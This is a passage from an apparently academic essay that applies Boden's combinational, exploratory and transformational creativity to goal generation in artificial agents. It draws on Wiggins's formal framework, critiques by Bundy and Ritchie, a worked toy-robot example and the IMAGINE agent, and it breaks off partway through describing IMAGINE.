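# Combinational, exploratory and transformational novelty in the goals of artificial agents

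## What are Boden's three kinds of creativity, and what is a space of goals?

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, studied for several decades how minds and machines can produce new ideas. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines being creative as being able to produce new, surprising and valuable ideas or artefacts. These include cooking recipes and steam engines as well as poems and scientific theories. She argues that people do this in three ways: they combine familiar ideas, explore a way of thinking whose rules stay fixed, or change those rules.

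Some artificial agents now generate goals as well as ideas, choosing what to attempt next without a person setting each task. Boden's distinction raises the question of whether such an agent can change the range of goals open to it, or can only recombine and search the goals its designers made available. This question makes sense only if goals, like ideas, form a space with rules.

### Conceptual spaces and the three kinds

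A conceptual space, in Boden's usage, is a structured style of thought, such as the sonnet, tonal harmony or a theory in chemistry. People normally pick one up from their culture. A set of generative rules defines the space, much as English grammar defines which sentences are English. Most of these rules stay implicit, so a person can recognise a style without being able to state its rules. Spaces vary in size, from noughts and crosses, where players have already made every possible move, to limericks, which nobody will ever use up.

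The rules give a definite meaning to the claim that someone "could not" have had an idea before. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, illustrates this with an odd sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top. Probably nobody had written it before she did, but any competent speaker could have, because the rules of English grammar could already generate it. An idea is radically original only if the existing rules could not generate it, so anyone who calls an idea radically original has to specify which rules they mean.

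That is often hard, and Boden admits that talk of conceptual spaces is largely metaphorical until someone writes the rules down. People have done so in some cases. Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, describes a grammar of three-dimensional shapes that generates Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses, along with new houses in the same style. A designer who follows it must decide on the fireplaces early, and other decisions depend on them, while balconies come late and affect little. Some rules are thus more fundamental than others, and changing them transforms the space more deeply.

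Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example is Macbeth's image of sleep as someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Sleep and knitting are both familiar, and the combination works because sleep mends a worried mind as the knitter mends the sleeve.

In exploratory creativity, the thinker keeps to the rules of a space and finds out what they permit. When Dickens put seven adjectives before the noun to describe Scrooge, he showed readers something that English grammar already allowed.

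Transformational creativity alters or drops a rule, which makes possible ideas that the old rules excluded. Boden's fullest example is the home key in Western music. A tonal piece started in its home key and had to finish there, and early pieces stayed in it throughout. Composers then began to modulate (change key) within a piece, at first only a few times and only between closely related keys. By the late nineteenth century a single bar might contain many modulations, and a listener could identify the home key only from the beginning and end of the piece. Arnold Schoenberg finally dropped the requirement of a home key and so moved from tonal to atonal music. He also proposed new constraints, such as using every note of the chromatic scale. Boden attaches some importance to these new constraints because she holds that constraints make creative thought possible and that discarding all of them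 would destroy it.

The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, concedes that exploration merges gradually into transformation, because any rule change, however trivial, makes some new structure possible. She would count superficial "tweaking" as exploration and leave it to judgement whether a change is deep enough to count as transformation. She cites Geraint Wiggins, who formalised her account, as holding that transformation is just exploration on a higher level.

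Combinational and exploratory creativity also overlap. In the 2009 article, Boden presents JAPE, a program that composes punning riddles, as one of the best computer models of combinational creativity. In a short essay for IAI, an online magazine, she writes that JAPE is really exploratory, since it works through a fixed set of joke templates. The uncertainty over how to classify JAPE matters here because some agents build their goals similarly, by filling slots in a template.

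### New to one mind, new in history

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative (P-creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative (H-creative) if nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is P-creative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, so an explanation of P-creativity covers both. Boden argues that no theory could explain H-creativity as such, because what survives in the historical record depends on things like floods, fashions and wars.

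When an agent invents a goal, the relevant novelty is novelty to that agent, which depends on what its own rules made available to it and not on human history. If a robot that had no means of representing tidiness came to pursue it, the robot's set of goals would be transformed, even though people have been tidying rooms for millennia. Conversely, a goal that nobody had ever pursued, such as a bizarre arrangement of four hundred blocks, could be one that the agent's rules had always permitted.

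Boden adds that the girl's remark would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the topic with her and had slipped one or more of the key ideas into the conversation. This caveat applies with more force to artificial agents, since their designers may have supplied nearly all the pieces of a goal in advance.

### What a goal is

Machine-learning researchers who study goal-setting mostly work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, starts from a definition in psychology of a goal as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. It turns this definition into a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact representation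 of the goal and R is a function that measures whether, or how far, the agent has reached it. Colas and colleagues call R the goal-achievement function; a shorter name is "achievement test".

For a robot arm that has to move a block, z is a set of target coordinates, and R returns 1 if the block's distance from them is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the goal is a sentence such as "grow any blue object", R is a classifier that detects whether the current situation satisfies the sentence. A goal can also be a set of weights on several objectives, in which case R is the weighted sum.

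A goal needs both members of the pair. A program that prints "make the room cheerful" but cannot check whether a situation is cheerful has not produced a goal in this sense. Under this definition, two agents can also share a phrase but have different goals, because their achievement tests differ. An agent is committed to a goal in that its choice of action depends on which z is currently in force.

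An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates, selects and pursues its own goals, without an external reward for each one. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) still uses the term for methods that let agents generate, select and practise their own goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) draws on the same line of work to add a goal-generating step to an agent built on a small language model.

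Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it chooses among goals, even if engineers fixed everything else. Such an agent may also learn to represent goals, to tell valid goals from invalid ones and to test for success, but the label does not require this. On their reading, Agent57, a system for playing Atari games, is autotelic if its selection mechanism counts as part of the agent, because at the start of each training episode it picks from a fixed set of ways to weigh the game's own reward against an internally generated one. An agent can therefore be autotelic whether or not its goal space can change.

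### Final ends and instrumental goals

Philosophers distinguish a final end, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. Colas and colleagues imagine an agent that decides to learn about knitting so that it can make a pullover for a friend's birthday. Learning to knit is instrumental because the agent would have no further reason to learn if the friend turned out to dislike wool.

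Much of the research on how agents discover goals concerns instrumental goals. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level part of the agent sets a sequence of sub-goals for a lower-level part. Some systems learn which sub-goals are useful, such as reaching a doorway that many successful routes pass through. Colas and colleagues don't count these methods as autotelic when the high-level goal comes from outside the agent.

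Similarly, an agent that invents a new means to an old end has not acquired a new end, however ingenious the means. An agent told to reach the far side of a maze may invent the goal of finding a key, then the goal of stacking crates to reach the key, but its final end is still to reach the far side. Anyone claiming that an agent has transformed its ends has to rule out the possibility that the apparently new end serves one the agent had from the start.

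### The rules of a goal space

A goal space is the set of goals that an agent can represent and adopt under its current rules. Four things could serve as the rules, and all four are easy to see in XLand, a collection of procedurally generated multiplayer game worlds that Colas and colleagues describe in their survey.

The first rule is a vocabulary. In XLand, engineers supplied a list of relations, including being near, being on, seeing and holding, and a list of things that can stand in these relations, including objects, players and floors. The second rule is a grammar, which in XLand is Boolean logic, so a goal is a formula that joins relations or their negations. The third rule is the set of features that an achievement test can use. A test for "near" requires positions, for example. If an agent's record of the world contained positions but no temperatures, the agent could have no testable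 goal about warmth, even if its vocabulary included the word. The fourth rule is a standard by which the agent or its training system chooses among goals. XLand keeps a goal for training if the agent is unlikely to score high on it, the agent is likely to score higher than a comparison policy, and the comparison policy does badly. Other systems favour goals in rarely visited regions of the goal space, or goals on which the agent's competence is changing fastest.

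The vocabulary, grammar and readable features determine which goals the agent can represent and test, while the standard for choosing determines which of these it adopts. The standard is still one of the rules, because the agent cannot adopt a goal that no standard would allow.

Boden's three kinds then carry over to goals as follows.

- Combinational novelty is a new goal that the agent makes by joining or substituting parts of goals it already has.
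- Exploratory novelty is a new goal that the present rules already allowed but that the agent had not reached.
- Transformational novelty is a new goal that became possible only because a rule defining the goal space changed.

An XLand agent that had pursued "hold an object" and "be near a player" separately, and then adopted both as a joint goal, would show combinational novelty. The grammar already allowed the joint goal, so the case is also exploratory, as with JAPE. This overlap matters little for the question of ends, because neither kind of novelty changes the rules. A transformational case would need a change to the rules, perhaps a new relation such as "warmer than" that no formula in the old vocabulary could express, together with a way to test whether it holds. Boden's point about tweaks also applies here. Adding one more object to the list changes a rule only trivially, and a serious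 claim of transformation would have to concern a more fundamental rule.

### Who has come near this application

Boden's conceptual spaces contain ideas and artefacts, and she did not apply her three kinds of creativity to goals. Where goals appear in her account, they tend to stay fixed. In the IAI essay, she writes that transformation often happens when a person finds that the existing style cannot produce a result they wanted. The person changes the style but still wants the same result. She comes closest to discussing goals in this way in a remark about BACON, a family of programs that rediscovered physical laws, including Kepler's third law, from experimental data. She writes that the programs found the answers themselves, but the programmers had spoon-fed them the questions, and that the greater achievement of the scientists they imitated may have been to ask whether there were any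 mathematical patterns to find. She concludes that BACON explored physics without transforming it. She does not treat asking a question as adopting a goal.

Several later works apply Boden's scheme to artificial intelligence, but not to goals. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) applies the three kinds to the concepts an agent uses to solve a task. It uses "exploratory" differently, to cover a search for concepts outside the agent's initial space, whereas Boden's exploratory creativity stays inside that space. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) maps the kinds onto the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which comes formally close to goals because the model includes a reward function. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) considers the tools of language-model agents and suggests that an agent able to make new tools could,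 in theory, transform its conceptual space.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a method for getting language models to reason creatively, is the clearest example of transformation in Boden's sense without a change of goal. The model first proposes altered rules or assumptions, then looks for a solution under them. To keep the goal unchanged, the method holds the task's essential requirements fixed and discards any rule change that fails to preserve the original task.

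McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths came much closer in *How Many Robots Does It Take?* (2015). They ask whether an agent's behaviour can count as creative if the agent cannot choose its own goals, and they treat creativity as a search for goals in a changing environment, whereas earlier work had treated it as the pursuit of a fixed goal. They say the difficulty arises with Boden's transformation of spaces, because a designer would then have to understand what it means for a computer to decide how to define its own search space. They argue that a robot will be adaptive enough for real creativity only if it can define its own goals.

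Their proposals are more modest. They recommend giving the robot an overall goal, such as playing a piece of music or amusing an audience, and letting its sub-goals adapt. In one suggested implementation, the robot chooses from a list. Under the distinction between final ends and instrumental goals, the robot gains only new instrumental goals. They also sketch a thought experiment in which one agent demonstrates a task, another tries to imitate it, and repeated failure leads to a new task. However, the rules of the game change the task, and both agents know in advance what they have to do. McGregor and colleagues also hope that goals nobody programmed will emerge from the interaction of many simple agents, but they grant that with simulated agents an outside observer presumably still has to interpret the pattern as a goal. They built no system to test these ideas, which they describe as indications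 for future research.

The cognitive science paper *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats the origin of goals as a basic challenge for any complete theory of goal-directed learning. It relates this problem to transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change a person's preferences and goals in ways they may be unable to predict. These cases clearly involve changes in goals, but they leave open whether the new goals were already among those the person could form.

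Colas and colleagues list the engineering version of this problem, "Imagining Creative Goals", among their open challenges. The methods they reviewed for choosing goals all draw on effects the agent already knows, from a range that engineers fixed or the agent learned from past outcomes. People, by contrast, imagine goals beyond anything they have experienced. They credit one agent, IMAGINE, with a step in this direction because it recombines the language of known goals. They measure a goal's creativity by its distance from past experience. This differs from Boden's measure, since a goal can be far from anything an agent has experienced and still be a sentence that its grammar allowed from the start.

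## Is changing a goal space different from searching a larger one?

An agent's goal may be new because the agent had not reached it before, or because a rule that used to exclude it has changed. Boden's account depends on telling these cases apart, and so does any extension of it to goals. But anyone who describes a change of rules can also describe a larger space that contained the new goal all along, in which the agent has only searched further.

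We need more exact definitions of a space and its rules than Boden gave to decide whether changing a goal space differs from searching a larger one. Wiggins (2006) tries to provide them in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. Like Boden, Wiggins wrote about ideas and artefacts, such as chorales and chemical theories, so applying his framework to goals goes beyond what he claimed for it.

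### The framework, with six goals as an example

Suppose a robot has three objects (a ball, a cup and a book) and two places to put them (a box and a drawer). All its goals have the form "put X in Y", so it has six goals. Its achievement test checks whether X is inside Y at a single moment.

Wiggins begins with a universe, U, in which every possible concept is a distinct point. U includes complete, unfinished and abstract concepts, and an empty concept, written ⊤, from which a creative process can start. He does not limit U to one subject, because that would rule out analogies between subjects. For the robot, U contains the six goals, "keep the ball moving for a minute", "make the room cheerful" and every other conceivable goal.

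He then needs a language for writing rules. This is L, the set of all sequences of symbols from some alphabet. A sequence in L does nothing by itself, so the framework also includes interpreters, which turn sequences into functions.

The constraint rules, R, decide what belongs to the space. An interpreter turns R into a function that gives every point in U a number between 0 and 1, and the points that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space C:

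C = ⟦R⟧(U)

The robot's R is roughly the rule that a goal has the form "put X in Y", where X is the ball, the cup or the book and Y is the box or the drawer. Six points in U score 1 and all the others score 0. (The counts here leave out the empty concept, which Wiggins's axioms put in every space.) R covers the vocabulary, the grammar and the features that an achievement test can read.

The traversal rules, T, describe how a particular agent moves through the space. A further interpreter takes R, T and the evaluation rules together and produces a function that turns one ordered list of concepts into the next, much as a search program updates its agenda. Starting from a list that holds only the empty concept, one applies this function again and again. Every concept that ever appears on the list is reachable:

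Reachable concepts = everything in ⟨⟨R, T, E⟩⟩ⁿ({⊤}), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the robot's T is "begin with 'put the ball in the box', then keep replacing the object with the next one on the list". The object changes from the ball to the cup to the book, then back to the ball. The robot reaches the three goals that involve the box but never reaches the three that involve the drawer, however long it runs.

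The evaluation rules, E, score how good a concept is, and correspond to the standard an agent uses to choose among its goals. To keep the example simple, let the robot's E accept every goal in C, so C is also the robot's goal space.

Wiggins separated R from T because he thought Boden had blurred them. Under her test, an idea is merely novel if it can be "described and/or produced by the same set of generative rules" as familiar ideas, as quoted on the University of Sussex page *Creativity identified with transformation*. However, a set of rules may describe something that a given person cannot produce. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale melody in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student struggling to do it for the first time. The rules of the style (R) may be the same for both, but their techniques (T) differ.

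### Two kinds of transformation

Changing either set of rules transforms a creative system. Wiggins calls a change to R an R-transformation and a change to T a T-transformation, and he identifies Boden's transformational creativity with R-transformation. His example, a favourite of Boden's, is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. The rules of chemical structure had allowed only chains, so Kekulé had to change what counted as a possible molecule. A change to T leaves the range of possibilities the same, but it may let a particular agent reach some of them for the first time.

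The robot needs only a T-transformation to get to the drawer. Adding "or replace the place" to T lets the robot reach all six goals without changing R. By the definitions in section 1, the three drawer goals are exploratory novelties, since the rules allowed them from the beginning.

Joining goals is less simple. Six goals make 15 pairs, but three of these would require one object to be in both places at once. The other 12 are compatible, such as "put the ball in the box and the cup in the drawer". If R already allows "and" between compatible goals, the 12 pairs belong to C and the robot finds them by exploring. If R allows only single goals, the pairs lie outside C and the robot cannot have them as goals until R changes. All 12 combine familiar parts in either case, so a combinational novelty can be exploratory for one agent and transformational for another, depending on their rules.

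"Keep the ball moving for a minute" requires a larger change. Nothing in the robot's vocabulary refers to motion or duration, so joining and substituting cannot produce the goal. R needs a new kind of term and an achievement test that follows an object over time, because a robot that only examines where things are at one moment cannot tell a moving ball from a still one.

For each version of the robot's rules, the table shows how many single goals and compatible pairs the robot may have, and how many of them it will ever reach.

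| Version of the rules | Goals allowed by R | Goals reached through T |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, in which T varies only the object | 6 | 3 |
| T also varies the place | 6 | 6 |
| R gains "and", T stays as it was originally | 18 | 3 |
| R gains "and", T varies the place and joins goals | 18 | 18 |
| R gains "keep X moving for a minute", T stays as it was originally | 9 | 3 |

In the third and fifth versions, R allows more goals, twelve in one and three in the other, but the robot does exactly what it did before because its way of generating goals never produces the new ones. Changing R therefore makes transformational novelty possible, but the agent also needs a T that can use the change. Wiggins allows for this when he judges a transformation's worth by whether the new R and T together lead the system to something valuable under E.

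An agent's technique T can also find something that its own constraint rules R exclude, because Wiggins lets the search function range over all of U. He calls this aberration.

### Transformation as a search among rule sets

Wiggins then concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity at the meta-level, which seems at first to undo the distinction he has just made. R and T are sequences of symbols in L, so changing them means getting from one sequence in L to another, which can also be described as a search. He therefore builds a second creative system whose universe is L itself. Its language, LL, describes how to make new rule sets out of old ones. The system has the same form as the original, with constraint rules that pick out the well-formed rule sets, traversal rules for moving between them, and evaluation rules for judging them.

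The robot's meta-level might work by editing R, with one traversal rule that inserts a symbol and another that deletes one. From the present R, a single edit could insert "and", which would make the 12 pairs possible. Deleting "drawer" instead would leave only three goals. The robot explores a space of possible rule sets, and each rule set gives it a different space of goals.

Bundy (1994) described transformation as a kind of generation before Wiggins developed his formalism. Alan Bundy, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, was responding to Boden's book in a published commentary, *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?* He pointed out that a program can treat a grammar as data, and that a "metagrammar" could then supply rules for modifying it. A metagrammar for mathematical theories might have rules for deleting axioms and adding new ones. What Boden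 called real creativity would then be the same process as what she called mere novelty, carried out one level up. *Generative Creativity* (Thornton, 2010), a set of lecture notes from Sussex, adds that changing a space involves exploration, because it means constructing new concepts.

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) still describes transformation this way, as exploring systems within a larger set of systems. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) describes an architecture of this kind by Toivanen and colleagues, in which meta-level modules modify the constraints on a search for songs. *Universe of Thoughts* has the same two levels. Its fixed task requirements act as constraint rules at the meta-level because they determine which new rule sets are allowed.

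Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist at Aberdeen, points out in *A closer look at creativity as search* (2012) that Wiggins's meta-level only sorts candidate systems into the recognisable, the valued and the reachable. It does not define what makes one system a transformation of another. To fix this, Ritchie starts the meta-level search from the current system. Any different system that this search can reach is a "revision", and a revision that also changes which concepts are acceptable is a "transformation". On this definition, a robot that starts to vary the place has revised itself, and a robot that gains the word "and" has transformed itself.

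The meta-level also has limits. If the robot's rule language contains symbols for objects, places and "and", and the interpreter can check only positions at one moment, no sequence of edits will produce a rule about motion. Producing one would require changing the rule language or the interpreter, which means working one level higher. Wiggins asks what it would mean to apply his construction again at that level, but leaves the question for future work. In an artificial agent, the levels have to stop at something the agent cannot rewrite. A critic can therefore say that any such agent, judged by its topmost rules, has only explored.

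### Widening the space to include everything

The simplest way to erase the distinction is to let C equal U. Every conceivable goal is then already in the space, so no change of R can add one. Wiggins introduced U partly to prevent this, arguing that if the space were equal to U, exploration could reach any point and transformation would be unnecessary. But his axiom allows a space to be as large as U, a slip that *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* corrects by requiring every space to be strictly smaller than U. Wiggins also seriously considers merging U and C, because it would give a simpler theory, but argues against it.

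His claim that exploration could then reach any point is too hasty, because he shows about a page later that T may be unable to reach some members of C. If we replace the robot's R with "any goal whatever" and leave T unchanged, the robot will still put the ball, the cup and the book in the box, in that order, indefinitely. For it to reach the goal "keep the ball moving for a minute", an engineer would have to give it a way of constructing goals about motion and a way of testing them. The change to R required the same additions, so calling the result a search of a larger space does not save any work.

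The larger space is also one that the agent itself cannot represent. Suppose the robot stores each goal as a pair of numbers, one from 1 to 3 for the object and one from 1 or 2 for the place. No pair of numbers means "keep the ball moving". Someone who says that this goal was in the space all along is describing a theorist's space, not the robot's. Transformation is always relative to a stated set of rules, and when the question is about an agent's goals, the relevant rules are the agent's own. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) likewise defines transformation relative to a presupposed space of possibilities, as producing forms that were impossible within that space.

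Whether a change counts as transformation also depends on when one starts observing. In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) treat learning before exploration as preparation and learning during it as transformation. They concede that the line between the two is subjective in real cases, so one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by fixing a starting point. If the robot acquires "and" during training and starts to pursue joint goals a week later, an observer who begins with the trained robot correctly sees exploration, while one who begins before training correctly sees a change of rules.

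People can also disagree about which parts of an agent are its rules. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* lists eleven ways to match Wiggins's framework to a reinforcement-learning agent and works out three of them. If the agent's "concepts" are the states of its world, the space is fixed because the agent cannot add a state. A change in its policy (its rule for choosing actions) then alters only how it traverses the space. If the concepts are instead transitions between states, and the space contains only those that are likely enough under the current policy, the same policy change in the same agent can alter the space itself.

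This is a real difficulty for creativity in general, but a smaller one for goals. Section 1 defines a goal as a representation paired with an achievement test, so R must be whatever determines which such pairs the agent can hold. One can then separate R from T within a single agent by asking what would happen if somebody gave it a goal. Ritchie similarly says that an agent should be able to recognise a good artefact without having a search method that would have created it. The original robot could store the goal "put the cup in the drawer", act on it and check the result, although it would never have come up with that goal itself. It could not store the goal "keep the ball moving for a minute".

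This way of locating R departs from Wiggins in one respect, because he thinks R should be in some sense external to the individual, as a musical style is, with a community agreeing on what falls under it. A lone robot has no community to decide what counts as a goal, so its R has to lie in its own machinery. The division between R and T then becomes one between the goals that machinery can accept and those it will generate.

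### Adding one arbitrary goal

A separate form of the objection grants that R can change and complains that changing it is too easy. Wiggins makes the case against Boden himself, by imagining several ways in which an agent might arrive at some elusive concept c. The concept might lie within C but be extremely hard to find, and the agent might find it anyway without changing its rules. Alternatively, c might lie just outside C, and the agent might alter R so that the new space is the old one plus c and nothing else:

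C′ = C ∪ {c}

Boden's theory ranks the second discovery above the first, but it is hard to see why unless c is very significant in itself. Alternatively, c may have been in C all along, and the agent reached it by changing T. Wiggins thinks an outside observer could probably often not tell these events apart. He concludes that the boundary between exploratory and transformational creativity in Boden's account is "ill-defined", and says others noticed this before him.

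Bundy had made this point with mathematics. Boden's view implies that a mathematician is really creative only when the theory itself changes, but changing a theory is easy. One can delete an axiom of group theory, or add a randomly generated formula as a new axiom. Boden could reject most of the resulting theories as useless, but Bundy replies that even with value set aside, a simple change should count for less than a radical one.

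Bundy also gives an opposing case. Larry Wos and his coworkers at Argonne National Laboratory used a theorem-proving program to settle open conjectures in fields such as ternary Boolean algebra, where human mathematicians had few intuitions to guide them. The program worked largely by brute force, sometimes generating millions of intermediate formulae before it found a proof. Mathematical journals published some of the results. By Boden's criterion this was mere novelty, since the program stayed inside a space already defined by the axioms and rules of inference. But when a human mathematician proves a conjecture that others could not, people usually call it creative, even though such proofs often seem only to combine the rules of inference of an existing theory. Bundy suggests that exploring a space should count as creative if the space is large and complex and the result comes from a little-explored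 part of it.

In *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, Ritchie (2006) asked how one could test Boden's claim that the highest form of creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. He concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support a falsifiable claim, though he did not think this should stop people from writing creative programs. His 2012 definition of transformation is precise but still allows trivial changes. Ritchie notes that two systems can satisfy it by differing in the acceptability of a single element, and he suggests that anyone who thinks of transformation as radical change may want to add to the definition.

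Under the bare definition, even a small change to the robot's R counts as a transformation. An engineer could append the clause "or put the cup in the sink" to R, which changes the space by adding one goal. Adding "sink" to the list of places instead would add three goals, and adding "and" would add 12. But the number of goals added is a poor way to grade transformations. The 12 pairs use only the old words and the old test of position, while "keep X moving for a minute" adds just three goals but requires the robot to represent time.

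The objection is right that, by definition, adding one arbitrary goal changes a goal space, just as adding one word changes a language. Transformation is therefore not automatically impressive, but this does not remove the difference between a goal the rules allowed and one they excluded. Boden's scale of depth, which depends on how fundamental the altered rule is, is more useful here than a sharper threshold would be. For goals, a rule is more fundamental if more of the agent's representations and tests depend on it.

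The definition should, however, exclude trivial changes to the rules that leave the conceptual space the same. Espírito Santo and colleagues represent an agent as a function that takes in a sequence of experiences and outputs a program, which defines its current conceptual space. They count an experience as transformative if it makes the agent output a different program. But two different programs can define the same space. They give the example of an agent that appends a comment to its rules recording how confident it is in them. Each new experience changes the comment, so every experience counts as transformative, even when the space stays the same. In such a case the text of R has changed but no new goal has become possible. Transformational novelty in the sense used here requires the set C to change as well as R.

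### A difference of degree

Some researchers accept the distinction but deny that it marks a difference in kind. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, present a program that designs spaceships for arcade games and periodically changes its measure of how different two ships are. They call the difference between exploration and transformation "quantitative rather than qualitative". Some searches have hard constraints that the searcher must break to find anything new. In others, results may never appear simply out of habit, because a painter always falls back on one technique or an inventor always analyses problems in the same order. By changing its measure of difference, the program finds ships that its earlier search could in principle have found but was very unlikely to.

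In practice, a goal that an agent will almost certainly never reach makes as little difference to the agent as a goal it cannot represent. The framework also allows for degrees, because R gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. C has a sharp boundary because Wiggins applies a threshold of 0.5 to these scores. Ritchie keeps the graded version alongside the sharp one and calls it a "fuzzy" conceptual space. If an agent's rules changed their rating of a kind of goal from 0.4 to 0.6, the goal would enter C, even though the agent's attitude to it had changed only slightly.

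However, running for longer can help an agent overcome a bias, but not a missing term. Suppose that at each step the robot's T has a one-in-a-million chance of replacing the place rather than the object. After a million steps, the robot has about a 63 per cent chance of having tried the drawer, and after ten million it has almost certainly done so. The chance that it has adopted a goal about motion remains zero throughout, because it has no term for motion.

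DeLeNoX has both kinds of limit. The networks that draw the ships can in theory represent any function, but the way the program reads their output allows at most one vertical black bar in each column of pixels. It can therefore draw a solid hull of almost any outline, but not two hulls one above the other with empty space between them. Liapis and colleagues say that their transformation adjusts the bias of the search and leaves the constraints in place, so the one-bar rule applies in every round. In Wiggins's terms, the program repeatedly changes how it searches but never changes R. The label "transformation" fits only if it includes changes to the search, as it does for Wiggins, who calls them T-transformation, but not for Boden.

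Differences of degree therefore arise mainly in T. They can also arise in R when an agent holds its constraints as graded preferences, and the date at which a goal entered such an agent's space may depend partly on the threshold one chooses for counting it as inside. The robot's rules are not graded, because it either has a way to represent duration or does not.

### Whether the agent must know its own rules

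Wiggins also defends the distinction on the basis of how a change of rules comes about. He argues that true transformational creativity requires the creator to be "in some sense aware" of the rules it is applying. He derives this from the meta-level construction, because an agent that searches among rule sets must be able to express its own R and T in the meta-language, or it would have nothing to start from. A lucky accident may also lead to something new, but he would class that separately as "serendipitous" creativity. He compares the awareness requirement to the self-awareness that people often cite as the difference between an artist and a craftsperson.

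For this argument, an agent is "aware" of its rules if it can access a description of them and act on that description. It need not be conscious. Bundy had explained that a program that stores its grammar as explicit statements can run the grammar to produce sentences and can also edit it to produce a new grammar. He thought that programs lose part of this advantage when their rules are built into procedures, and all of it when their knowledge is "subsymbolic", as in a neural network. The claim about neural networks now needs some qualification, because *Universe of Thoughts* gets a neural network to work with rules written as text. A network can therefore at least revise rules that it has stated, whatever access it has to its own weights.

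Bundy proposed a related requirement. Mathematicians reflect on which methods to use when searching for a proof, whereas Wos's program searched largely blindly. They sometimes invent a new method partway through, which their colleagues may value more than the proof. He suggested that real creativity might arise when a system reasons about how it is generating something while generating it. But he doubted that this or any other computational test would succeed, because he suspected that "creative" is an everyday word for aspects of many different processes that don't form a well-defined family of computations.

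The awareness condition rules out some cases that shouldn't count in an agent's favour. If a memory fault or an engineer added "sink" to the robot's list of places, the robot would have new goals without having transformed anything. But the condition doesn't rule out trivial changes, because a robot that can read and edit its rules can add a pointless goal as easily as it can introduce a representation of time.

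The awareness condition also does not settle whether a space has changed. After the memory fault, the robot can adopt goals that it could not represent the day before, whether or not it has access to R. Wiggins's later work with Espírito Santo and Cardoso reflects this by defining transformation without an awareness condition. The definition requires only that the agent's rules differ after a new experience, so it even covers an agent that changes its rules at every step based only on how many experiences it has had. It is better to treat transformation and credit as separate questions. A change in R makes a novelty transformational, and the agent's access to R bears on whether the agent deserves credit for it.

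### When the goal language can express any computable goal

Unlike the robot, with its tiny goal language, an agent that can write its achievement tests in a general-purpose programming language can express any goal whose achievement a program could check. No addition to the language can give it another computable goal, so R-transformation in the strict sense seems impossible. The distinction still applies in three ways. First, the agent may be working under a narrower set of rules than its language permits, and that set can change. Espírito Santo and colleagues let their agents write rules as programs in a single fixed language that can express any computation, and still count it as transformation when an agent replaces its current program. Second, if there is no narrower set, T still affects which goals the agent reaches, because an agent that can write every program will in practice write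 very few of them, just as DeLeNoX favours particular shapes although its networks could in theory represent any function. Third, a program can test only the data it receives. An agent with a universal language but only position data could have endless goals about where things are and how they move, including keeping the ball moving for a minute, but none about warmth.

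## What kind of novelty have goal-generating agents produced so far?

Researchers have built systems that generate goals, and we can ask the same questions about them as about the imaginary robot in section 2: what are the rules of the goal space, who wrote them, and did they ever change? Two systems are fairly easy to classify because their builders described in detail the language in which each one forms goals. IMAGINE (2020) is an agent in a simulated world that makes up goals by swapping words in sentences it has received. The Goal Program Generator (2024) writes games for a person to play in a room full of toys.

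### A world with three verbs

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an agent designed to overcome the limit described in section 1, that autotelic agents could only aim for effects like those they already knew. Children can describe something that has never happened to them and then try to make it happen, and IMAGINE has a simple version of this ability.

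Its world, called Playground, is a flat area that contains three objects at a time. The objects come in 32 types, including dogs, cactuses, sofas and water, which belong to five categories such as animals, plants and furniture. The agent appears as a hand that can move around and grasp or release objects. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, and plants grow when it brings them water, but furniture never grows.

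The researchers wrote a grammar with three verbs to describe what the agent can achieve:

- "Go" takes a zone, as in "go bottom left".
- "Grasp" takes a colour and an object, as in "grasp red cat".
- "Grow" takes a colour and a living thing, as in "grow green animal".

The word "any" can replace the colour, and a category can replace the type of object. The grammar generates 256 goals, all achievable.

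IMAGINE starts without this grammar or any goals expressed in words. It gets sentences from a second program, the "social partner", which acts as a caregiver. At the start of each episode, the agent states a goal, and the partner sets out the objects needed for that goal along with some distracting ones. At the end, the partner gives the agent the sentences that describe what it has achieved, and the agent adds them to its known goals. Colas and colleagues programmed the partner to withhold some of the 256 sentences so that they could later test the agent on goals it had never received from the partner.

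### How IMAGINE makes up a goal

The agent creates new goals by swapping words that seem interchangeable. It treats two words as equivalent if it has received two sentences that differ only in those words. For example, after receiving "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as equivalent. If it has also received "grasp green tree", it can generate the goal "grow green tree", although the partner has never mentioned growing a tree.

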